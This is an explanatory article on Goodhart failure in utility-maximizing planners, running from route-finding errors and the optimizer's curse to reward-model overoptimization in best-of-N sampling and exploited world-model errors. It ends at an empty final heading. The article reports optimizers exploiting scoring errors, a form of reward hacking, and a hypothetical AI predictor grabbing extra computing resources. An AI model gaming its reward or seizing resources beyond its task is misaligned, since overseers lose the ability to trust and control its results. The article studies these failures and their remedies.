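# Goodhart failure in planners that choose actions by predicted utility

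## What is a planner that chooses by predicted utility?

A planner is a computer system that predicts the outcome of each available action, scores each predicted outcome with a utility function, and selects the action with the highest score. Route finders and chess programs work roughly this way. Goodhart failure occurs when such a system selects an action because its score is too high, and the action then turns out worse than its score indicated. The name comes from Goodhart's law, an observation about economic statistics that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers later adopted.

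A route planner is a simple example. It ranks routes by predicted travel time, and if its map is old, it may still show a bridge that collapsed years ago. The route over the bridge is short and, because nobody drives it, free of traffic, so it ranks first. A lawsuit in North Carolina alleges a similar failure. Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory. Carrier Management (2023) reports that his family's suit claims the bridge had collapsed nine years earlier, that nobody had repaired it, and that Google Maps directed him across it. According to Fortune (2023), the court filing includes emails from a Hickory resident who told Google in September 2020 that the app was sending drivers over the bridge, and a confirmation from November 2020 that the company was reviewing her correction. Whether or not the suit succeeds, a planner with a sensible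 ranking rule will recommend a road that no longer exists if one out-of-date entry in its data makes that road rank first.

### The pseudocode of May 2011

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote down a general version of such a system in an email of 18 May 2011. He was arguing with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, about the value of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worked on the safety of advanced AI. The emails appear in Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Karnofsky called his system the "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as people across all intellectual tasks. In plain words, the program runs as follows:

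1. Read the user's request and build a utility function from it.
2. Take the next action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Give that action and the available data to a prediction function, which returns an expected outcome.
4. Give the outcome to the utility function, which returns a number.
5. If the number beats the best one so far, keep it and the action that earned it.
6. At the end of the list, report the action that is left.

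Five days earlier, Karnofsky had sketched a shorter, two-line program that predicts what would follow from one hypothetical action, supplied by the user, and prints the prediction. The prediction may be wrong, but the program doesn't search a long list of actions and select the one for which its prediction is most overoptimistic. The comparison in step 5 turns a forecaster into a planner and introduces most of the problems with planners.

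Karnofsky made an assumption about nearly every part. He assumed that the function that interprets the request identifies what the speaker wants about as well as a person would. The data and the list of actions are both fixed, and there is more data than any human could process. The prediction function uses a human-quality method to turn data into predictions, but runs on better hardware. The report works like Google Maps, breaking the chosen action into parts and displaying predictions for different times and conditions. He thought only the prediction function had to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers. As a precedent, he had told Tallinn on 12 May that once people worked out how to make a computer do arithmetic, computers surpassed them at it practically overnight, without rewriting any of their own code.

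Karnofsky then asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. Tallinn replied a week later that it was definitely the prediction function, and by 22 June he was calling it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He was mainly worried about side effects. A system that could predict that well might grab extra computing resources while working out an answer, or its developers might use it to improve its own code. Karnofsky answered that prediction is only a calculation, and that a program can estimate the consequences of an action without carrying it out.

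The same function's predictions can also be wrong. If it predicts only as well as a human, it will make the mistakes a human would. Better hardware lets it evaluate more actions per second but doesn't by itself make any one prediction more accurate, though the larger dataset might.

Karnofsky also made the other parts of the program seem less problematic than they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute a year later in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He listed four components that the sketch names without saying how they work: the grasp of what the user wants, the model of the world, the search for a plan, and the explanation to the user. The first two determine the number each action gets.

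### Score, true value and error

A little notation keeps the two apart. Call any action or plan that the planner considers a candidate, and write it a. Let p(a) be the outcome that the prediction function expects from a, and U the utility function. The score of the candidate is then

S(a) = U(p(a)).

Let r(a) be the outcome that would really follow, and W the utility function that the designers or users had in mind, whether or not anyone managed to write it down. The true value is V(a) = W(r(a)), and the error is the score minus the true value:

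e(a) = S(a) − V(a).

A positive error is an overestimate. Adding and subtracting U(r(a)), the number the planner would have given to the real outcome, splits the error in two:

e(a) = [U(p(a)) − U(r(a))] + [U(r(a)) − W(r(a))].

The first bracket is the damage from a wrong prediction and the second is the damage from a wrong utility function. (For outcomes that involve chance, put an average in each place; the split still works.)

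The bridge error belongs in the first bracket. Suppose the driver cares only about travel time, and the score is minus the predicted minutes. The predicted times are 12 minutes over the bridge and 17 by the highway, so the scores are −12 and −17 and the planner chooses the bridge. Suppose also that the driver, unlike Paxson, sees the gap, turns round and gets home after 40 minutes. The true value of the bridge route is then −40 and its error is 28, all due to the map. If the highway would have taken 18 minutes, its error is 1.

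For the second bracket, suppose a driver is towing a caravan. The planner recommends a single-track lane, predicting 25 minutes against 35 on the main road, and the lane does take exactly 25 minutes. But the driver has to keep reversing into gateways to let tractors past, and she would have accepted a 45-minute journey to avoid that. On her own scale the lane has a utility of −45, so the error is 20, and it comes entirely from a utility function that counts only minutes. A newer map would not have changed the recommendation, because the predicted time was already correct.

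The planner compares candidates only by S(a), without separate access to either bracket. It therefore can't distinguish a road with an excellent true value from a poor road with a large positive error if their scores are equal. The two brackets can also have opposite signs and partly cancel, so correcting only one may increase the total error.

The first bracket can also be wrong when the data are fresh. Spider's Web's *Przestałem ufać Mapom Google'a. Trzy grzechy nawigacji, przez które tracę nerwy* (2026), a Polish driver's complaint about Google Maps, gives an example. The app infers the state of a road from the movement of anonymous phones, so a few builders driving along a closed road can make it look open. This is the columnist's explanation, not Google's, but it illustrates the general difficulty, because moving phones usually do mean an open road.

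### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Moving phones, for example, are a proxy for an open road, and the planner's own score is a proxy for true value. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a narrower definition that suits planners better. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four forms.

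- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise: the route with the shortest predicted time is likely to be one whose time the planner has underestimated.
- **Extremal.** Selection reaches candidates unlike the ones on which anybody checked the proxy: a planner whose speed estimates come from ordinary roads turns up a forestry track with an astonishingly good time, and the estimates don't hold on forestry tracks.
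- **Causal.** Acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal: the planner recommends an empty lane to everyone, and the lane is no longer empty.
- **Adversarial.** Somebody with other aims exploits the proxy: villagers who want less through traffic file false reports of a closure, and the planner sends the cars elsewhere.

The regressional form is the simplest. In the paper's simple model, the metric is the goal plus a normally distributed error, so e(a) in the notation above is a random draw. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is closely related to the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, where the estimate for the top-scored option tends to be too high even when each estimate is unbiased. The extremal form also arises from selection alone. The causal form, by contrast, requires someone to act, and it can occur even when the planner's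 model of the world was accurate until that action.

A causal case, mixed with an ordinary data error, occurred in Scotland in September 2026. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reported days of major traffic problems. According to Kurir's Serbian-language account, *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, Google Maps showed an open part of the A9, a main road, as closed and diverted drivers to a single-track road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. Cars, caravans, campers and a large coach met where there was no room to pass, and one of each pair had to back up. A drive that normally takes about ten minutes took up to 45.

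The false closure made the A9's score too low, while the diversion's score was too high. Ten minutes was a fair estimate for the lane on a normal day, but scores based on it were wrong because so many drivers took the advice. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their four forms of Goodhart failure often occur together, and working out how much of the delay each form caused takes some care here.

### Searching a part of the options

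Step 2 of Karnofsky's program goes through all possible actions, which no planner can do except on small problems. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. A machine that scored a billion plans per second would need about three thousand years to score them all.

Real planners sample some of the candidates, or search through them in a clever order. Google Maps doesn't check every route, Yudkowsky pointed out, and he described how he would start designing such a program. The standard technique is A* search (pronounced "A star"), which extends partial routes outward from the starting point and always works next on the one with the lowest value of

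f = g + h,

where g is the cost so far and h a quick estimate of the cost that remains, for instance the straight-line distance at top speed. If h never overestimates, A* finds the cheapest route without looking at most of the map. When even this is too slow, weighted A* multiplies h by some factor w greater than 1. The search then heads for the destination more greedily, and its result is sure only to cost no more than w times the optimum. Which route comes out now depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the utility function.

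A planner may not find the best action even when it can score each candidate exactly. For example, anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but according to Yudkowsky, it took about thirty years to develop a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and that program still doesn't always find the shortest solution. For problems as broad as the ones Karnofsky had in mind, Yudkowsky expected the algorithm to produce, at best, a good answer from among those it can easily invent.

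A planner's search strength is how hard it selects for a high score. The simplest measure is the number of candidates it compares. A planner that takes the best of 10,000 sampled routes searches harder than one that takes the best of ten, even if both use the same map and utility function. Manheim and Garrabrant instead use a threshold c and keep only the states of the world whose metric is at least c, so raising c increases the selection pressure. The two measures are roughly equivalent, because the best of n random candidates typically falls in about the top 1/n of all candidates. (The count is a poor measure for A*, which rules out whole regions of the map without scoring any complete route through them.) Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and so consider them especially critical in AI. Search strength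 is separate from accuracy, and one can increase it without changing any error e(a).

### Showing the plan instead of carrying it out

The last step of the 2011 program reports an action, but it could as easily execute the action. A planner has a display-only interface if it reports its chosen action to a person and executes nothing. The reviewer is the person who reads the report and decides whether to act on it. Google Maps, as ordinarily used, has a display-only interface, and the drivers in Hickory and on the A9 were its reviewers.

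A year after the emails, Karnofsky (2012) argued in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* that the institute had neglected this arrangement, which was one of his main objections to it. A reader reposted the passage for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The passage compares two programs, a "tool" and an "agent", that both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action. The tool instead summarizes the calculation for its user, including the intermediate outcomes to expect and the other actions that scored well. (The 2011 loop discarded these alternatives.) Karnofsky argued that a programmer can choose the tool version whenever the calculation can be separated from the second step, and he believed that nearly all modern software allows this.

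He claimed that an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximize anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its display to deceive anyone. A user who dislikes the proposed route can change the constraints and ask again. If more data would help, the program can report that and leave people to collect it. In the emails with Tallinn, he had added that the user must have good intentions and, in particular, be willing to let other people act as a check. He thought the same program would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. He also acknowledged that a tool might sometimes misinterpret a question, score the options poorly and rank the wrong one first.

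## Why does picking the top score favour overestimates?

The optimizer's curse is easiest to see when a planner compares ten candidates with the same true value. Each score is that value plus a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so the highest score is almost certainly an overestimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They were writing about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always follows such advice should expect to be disappointed on average. (Auction theory has a close relative, the winner's curse: among builders bidding for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.)

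### The proof and the size of the effect

The general proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, compares the top-scored candidate, here t, with the candidate that really is best, here b:

S(t) − V(t) ≥ S(t) − V(b) ≥ S(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, and the second because t has the highest score. The right-hand side is the error of b, a fixed candidate, and it averages zero if the scores are unbiased. So the winner's average error is at least zero, and it is positive whenever noise sometimes changes which candidate wins.

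To find the size of the overestimate, suppose the true values are equal and the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If one error stays below x with probability F(x), all n of them do so with probability F(x)^n. The average of the largest error is therefore

∫ x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) dx,

where f is the density of the bell curve. This comes to 0.85 for three candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The growth is slow, roughly the square root of the logarithm of n, but it never stops. A route planner whose predictions have a standard deviation of four minutes, choosing among ten equally fast routes, will promise a journey about six minutes too short.

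The expected overestimate is largest when the candidates have equal true values. When their true values differ a lot, the planner usually picks the best candidate, and the error in its score is close to a typical one. Smith and Winkler tried three candidates whose true values were spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. The planner then picks the best one 73 percent of the time, and the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 standard deviations, the figure for equal values, to 0.54. With a spacing of two standard deviations, it picks the best one 92 percent of the time and the expected overestimate is 0.21. The original paper reported a faster decline, to 0.22 and 0.05, but in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced those figures to an error in their simulation.

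The bias is also weaker when the options share errors. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each estimated too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one option is overestimated. If both estimates rest on the same wrong assumption, they are both too high or both too low, and choosing between them adds no bias. A navigation app that underestimates traffic everywhere will underestimate journey times, but that error won't make it choose a bad road.

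A planner that makes many choices in a row can overestimate the value of its pick each time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, describes decision trees with a choice between two options in each branch. An analyst who always takes the better-looking option, then uses the same estimates to value the whole tree, will value it too highly. For one choice between two equal options with standard normal errors, the overestimate is 0.56 on average, so a plan with 20 such choices would score about 11 too high.

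According to the blog post, the optimizer's curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If ten candidates are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking the one with the most favourable error. Whether overestimation leads to a worse choice depends on the other candidates.

### When harder search still helps

When the candidates' true values also differ, each true value and each error can be modelled as an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The scores then have variance 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41, and the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each supplies half of any given score, and the winner's true value averages only about 1.77.

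A user who took the 3.55 at face value would get only half the value they expected. Comparing 100 candidates was still a good idea, because a random candidate is worth 0 on average and the highest-scoring of ten is worth 1.09. Comparing 1,000 is better still, giving a winner with a score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. The winner's error and true value both grow as more candidates are compared.

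### One flawed candidate in a thousand

A small change reverses this. Suppose each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed candidate scores 10 but has a true value of −5, like a route over a collapsed bridge. The other candidates are as before. They essentially never score 10, so a flawed candidate wins whenever the planner considers one.

With 1,000 candidates, the chance that none is flawed is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The expected true value of the winner is therefore 0.37 × 2.29 + 0.63 × (−5), which is about −2.3. The same calculation gives the other rows:

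| Candidates compared | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The true value peaks at about 1.27, near 40 candidates, and then falls. The score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the score would not notice the decline.

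Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. The flaw raises the average error of a random candidate from 0 to only 0.015, and the root-mean-square error from 1.00 to 1.11. An inspector who checked 100 random candidates by hand would have a 90 percent chance of finding no flawed ones. The scores are accurate enough for the candidates people usually look at, but a planner with high search strength selects from the others.

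### Light and heavy tails

The two examples differ because of the tail (the far end) of the error distribution. A very high score can come from a very high true value, a very large error, or some of each. As search strength rises, the planner picks actions with higher and higher scores, and what it gets depends on which of these sources is most likely at those scores.

If true values and errors follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a score of 20 most likely combines a true value of 10 with an error of 10, because one draw of 20 is much rarer than two draws of 10. Bell curves are light-tailed, but some distributions, such as those of financial returns, are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, a score of 20 most likely comes from an error of nearly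 20 on a candidate with an ordinary true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turned this into a theorem. Write the score as V + X, with V the true value and X the error, and keep only candidates whose score is at least t. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When two independent errors add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself.
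- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then the average of V among the candidates that pass the threshold tends to the average of V among all candidates as t goes to infinity. In that limit, the planner's choice has a very high score but is no better on average than a random pick. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove a result for light tails. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for the bell curve, and V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected candidates grows without bound.

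Under these assumptions, heavy-tailed errors bring the planner's result back to the average, but no lower. Independent errors in general can't bring it below the average, because a higher true value never lowers a candidate's chance of winning, so the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate. The flawed candidates lower the result to −5 because their errors aren't independent of true value, and the large errors come with low true values. This happens without a heavy tail, since no flawed candidate has an error above 15.

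Light tails are therefore little comfort without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a neat counterexample in a footnote. True values follow the bell curve. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 get normal errors with variance 4, and the scorer rates all others perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, yet extremely high scores come almost entirely from the noisy, mediocre band. (The footnote gives the limit of the selected true value as 0. A direct calculation puts it at 1, the top of the band, but the point stands, because more search stops helping.)

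Kwa and colleagues examined which case applies to reward models, the neural networks that developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. They generated 16,000 short texts with Llama 7B-chat, scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. A directed search for high-scoring strings produced only modest gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, though the tail of the score isn't quite the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues also think independence probably fails in practice.

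### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law under the name Goodhart's Curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, says that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy U, which people hoped to align with their true values V, "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". In the terms used here, the planner tends to choose candidates with large positive errors, and this tendency gets worse as its search strength grows.

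An optimizer can "seek out" overestimates without having a motive to do so. Arbital compares it to a genie that grants a wish badly without being evil. The optimizer looks for very large values of U, which are unusually likely to be too high. Karnofsky's 2011 program, which only compares scores, would also favour overestimates.

For unbiased scores, Ben-Haim's inequality guarantees that the winner's average error isn't negative, and in both numerical examples that error grows with the number of candidates. But picking the top score doesn't favour overestimates with every imperfect proxy. If a proxy gives each candidate exactly half its true value, a top candidate worth 4 gets a score of 2, which is an underestimate, and the planner still makes the best possible choice. The effect requires errors that sometimes put the wrong candidate first.

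The entry also makes the stronger claim that powerful optimization is liable to "blow up" any error in the utility function. The example with two bell curves is a counterexample, and Arbital includes a version credited to Scott Garrabrant. If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest proxy is still the best strategy and probably yields a very high true value. Arbital therefore says that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Theorems by Kwa and colleagues give some of these conditions for independent errors. The conditions for dependent errors, which do worse damage, are less well understood.

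### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which they described as "disciplined skepticism". The planner should treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what it knew beforehand. If true values have a normal prior distribution with mean m and variance τ², and a score has a normal error with variance σ², the corrected estimate is

m + (S − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

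The fraction is between 0 and 1, so it shrinks every score toward the prior mean, and it shrinks noisier scores more. When true values and errors are both standard normal, the fraction is one half. The winning score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, which equals the winner's average true value.

The raw scores are right on average for a given true value. But when the planner chooses, it has only the scores and not the true values, so it needs estimates that are right on average for a given score. The correction provides these if the prior and the error model are correct. The action with the highest shrunken estimate is then, on average, worth as much as estimated.

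Shrinking the scores toward the prior mean often leaves the choice unchanged. When all the scores are equally reliable and all the candidates share a prior, every score shrinks by the same factor, which improves the reported number but can't change the order. The order can change when reliability differs. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 4, a score of 6 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 6 × 4/13, or 1.85. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks only to 4 × 4/5, or 3.2, so the second candidate now ranks first.

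Differences in reliability can do serious harm if the planner ignores them. In an example on Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five others lose $20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. The planner will pick a losing action about 90 percent of the time, and the winning estimate will be close to $100 on average. A reader's comment under the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have been distorted using two 20-sided dice, and the highest is 60. Picking the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

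Another reader of that post objected that the adjustment replaces one set of estimates with another and might hide old mistakes. The objection is partly right, because the adjustment is only as good as the prior and the error model. If the planner in the last numerical example wrongly believes that the first candidate's error variance is 1, it shrinks that candidate's score of 6 only to 4.8, and the unreliable candidate again beats the reliable one. Among thousands of candidates, those whose unreliability the planner has underestimated will still be overrepresented at the top of the corrected list. According to Arbital, a wide search can be expected to find any large flaw in the prior or the variance estimates.

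A planner that corrects its scores on the assumption that all errors are standard normal halves every score. The flawed candidate drops from 10 to 5 and the best ordinary one among 1,000 drops from 4.58 to 2.29, so the planner still picks the flawed one, which is actually worth −5. Under the correct error model, a score of 10 practically always means a flaw, so the planner would value that candidate at −5 and pass over it. Searching harder would then improve the result again. The correction therefore fully repairs the choice, but only if somebody already knows what the flaw looks like.

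An agent can know that its scores may be wrong and still choose the same actions. The blog post *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows its proxy differs from the true objective but thinks errors in either direction are equally likely. The possible errors cancel, so the agent keeps maximizing the proxy. The post then shows that the agent's choice changes if it also knows that maximizing the proxy outright is worse than some default policy. A commenter replied that the gain may be small, because unless the errors have a known structure, the agent can find another policy with a high proxy value that this added fact doesn't rule out.

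*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) notes that no unbiased estimator exists for the value of the best option, and that researchers in several fields have rediscovered the bias in the obvious estimator, the highest sample average.

### Language models that pick the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling applies the planner's rule to a language model. The model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. Experimenters can strengthen the search by raising N and see how the real quality of the answers changes.

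Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) introduced the term "overoptimization" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As Kwa and colleagues describe their result, optimizing against small reward models eventually lowered the true quality of the output. This should not have happened if the reward models' errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent, because the features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They allow that the reward models in the earlier study may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

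Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much best-of-N can lose. Let ε² be the mean squared error of the reward model on the language model's typical answers, R the range of the true reward, and C a measure of how rare good answers are in the model's output. Once N is large enough, the shortfall compared with a good way of answering is, up to a constant, at most

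R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because a reward model with a small mean squared error ε² can still be badly wrong about one answer in N. An error of size d on that answer adds only d²/N to the average, so d can be as large as √(N · ε²). In the example, a mean squared error of 0.225 allows an error of 15 on one answer in 1,000, since 15² / 1,000 = 0.225.

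Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N · ε²), so a tighter proof couldn't remove the second term. These are worst cases, and the loss with an actual reward model may be smaller. Even with the best choice of N, the loss in such cases shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks as ε. For ε = 0.01, the losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

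They propose a method that reaches the better rate. It draws an answer at random from those above a certain score, and a separate setting controls how strongly it favours higher-scoring answers. Drawing more samples can't push the result below a guaranteed floor. In an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of several language models first rose with ordinary best-of-N and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy held steady. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies another compromise, Soft Best-of-n, which gives finer control over the balance between sampling from the original model and taking the top-scoring answer.

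Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran the rise and fall up to N = 512. Their language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an answer counted as good only if it was correct. They compared three ways of choosing among the samples: by the reward model, by the reward model's score minus a penalty for unfamiliar answers, and by the penalty alone. To compute the penalty, they trained a small network on typical GSM8K answers to predict the reward model's internal features. A large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. Accuracy in percent was as follows, with the best result at any N before the slash and the result at N = 512 after it:

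| Test set | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, the answers that the reward model ranked first out of 512 were almost all wrong. Independent errors could at worst reduce accuracy to that of a single random answer, so any fall below that level means that the model gives higher scores to some feature associated with wrong answers. Yu and colleagues suspect that this feature is length. On one question, the model ranked a long answer about quantities of laundry first out of 1,000, although the answer halves the wrong person's load. On another question, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

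The penalty helped on all three test sets, and on the two harder ones the program did best when it made no use of the reward model. According to the paper's text, accuracy on GSM8K rises with N throughout, but the paper's table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak, so the penalty reduces the problem without quite removing it. The language model is small, and most of the results come from one reward model, so the effects may not be the same size in larger systems.

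The results also depended on how the penalty was built. When Yu and colleagues built it from the features of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. A more elaborate predictor did slightly worse than a simple one because it learned to reconstruct unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones. The long laundry answer probably fell from first place to 996th because it ignored the required format, which made it look unusual. Since the penalty measures unfamiliarity, a wrong answer in the usual format could well go unpenalised.

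## How are errors in the prediction function exploited?

In the examples so far, the errors were assumed to be random draws or limited to one flawed candidate in a thousand. When a planner learns about the world from recordings, its errors tend to lie in particular places, and the search tends to find them. To isolate this effect, suppose the utility function is correct, so that all of a candidate's error comes from the prediction.

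Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated prediction errors from scoring errors in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner uses a world model, a prediction function learned from data, to predict what the camera will see after each candidate sequence of actions. It then scores each sequence by how closely the prediction matches a picture of the goal. When they applied the same scoring rule to what the camera actually saw, it separated successes from failures with a value of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The value fell to 0.54 when they applied the rule to the model's predictions. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

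### From gaps in the data to a bad plan

Developers fit a world model to recordings of actions and their results, adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded results. This corrects errors about situations in the recordings, but errors about other situations remain because they don't increase the training loss. The model's prediction for an unfamiliar action looks just as definite as its prediction for a familiar one.

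The planner's search can reach actions unlike those in its training data. A common procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws a few hundred random action sequences, keeps the highest-scoring few, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this about 30 times. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, point out that minimising the predicted distance to the goal does nothing to keep the actions or the predicted states within the range of the data, though they don't claim that every optimised plan leaves that range.

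Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, traced one exploited error to the training data. In the Wall task, a simulated agent must go through a door into the next room. The data recorded its movements as both video frames and position numbers, but one unit of action moved the agent two units in the frames and only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and so underestimated by half how far an action moves the position. CEM's failing plans used actions that were too large, and the model predicted that they would reach the goal. CEM's final plans solved 39 percent of the problems, compared with 82 percent after Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further. The usual check on held-out data had not revealed the error, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

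A plan can also be unfamiliar even if each of its actions is ordinary. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3 percent of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data. Limiting every action to that range did not change how often CEM found a working plan and then replaced it with a failing one. The failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

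Errors can grow larger in longer plans. *CARE-WM* (2026) explains that the model receives real observations during training but its own previous predictions during planning. A mistake at step 3 is therefore part of the input at step 4. If each step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the earlier errors by 1.1, the total is about 16 after 10 steps and over 1,100 after 50.

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) looked for such mismatches in 52 failed attempts at a cube-moving task. It compared the predicted distance to the goal just before the robot acted with the predicted distance when the planner had seen the result and started again. In 35 of the failures, the second figure was more than five times the first. (Some rise would occur even with perfect predictions, because the first figure comes from the end of a search and the second from the beginning of a new one.)

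A planner can also err by scoring only the average predicted outcome, as Karnofsky's 2011 program does. Suppose a drone's average predicted position is a metre from a cliff face, but there is a 2 percent chance that a gust blows it into the rock. The utility function scores only the average position, which is safe, so the possible crash doesn't affect the score. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) therefore recommends that the planner keep the whole distribution of predicted outcomes and score each branch.

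Comparing scores then selects among all these errors. Unlike simple best-of-n, CEM draws each round's new candidates near the previous winners. If those candidates won because of an overestimate, the next round searches near that overestimate. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from the same round. In round 10, on average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44 percent did, so more than half of the predicted difference CEM was selecting on was model error.

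Such a planner sometimes fails because its search misses a good solution, rather than because it exploits a prediction error. Jia and colleagues examined 20 failures of the cross-entropy method (CEM) in PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. In 17 of them, the model gave a known solution a better score than any candidate they had recorded, so the planner would have chosen that solution if the search had found it.

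### Correlation mistaken for cause

A model can also mislead a planner about actions for which the model has plenty of data. Suppose a navigation company's records show that drivers average 21.5 minutes by a back lane and 27.4 minutes by the main road. Nine in ten drivers on the lane are locals, who know every bend and take 20 minutes, while visitors take 35. On the main road, only two in ten drivers are locals. Locals take 25 minutes there, and visitors take 28.

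A planner that knows only the averages sends a visitor down the lane and promises 21.5 minutes. She takes 35, when the main road would have taken her 28. The records are accurate, and the model correctly forecasts how long the next driver on the lane will take, as long as drivers choose their own roads. It has learned that the lane and short journeys go together, and the planner acts as if the lane made the journeys short. More records of the same kind would only make the 21.5 more precise. The company would have to record who is local, or send some drivers down each road at random. (This isn't the A9 case, where the advice itself filled the diversion with traffic.)

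Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, write the distinction as two probabilities. A model trained on recordings learns P(Y | X = x, A = a), the distribution of outcomes Y among recordings with scene x and action a. A planner needs P(Y(a) | X = x), the distribution of outcomes if it sets the action to a. Kim and colleagues assume standard conditions under which the two are equal. Roughly, the scene has to include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. The lane example fails this condition because the scene leaves out whether the driver is local.

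### Value inversions

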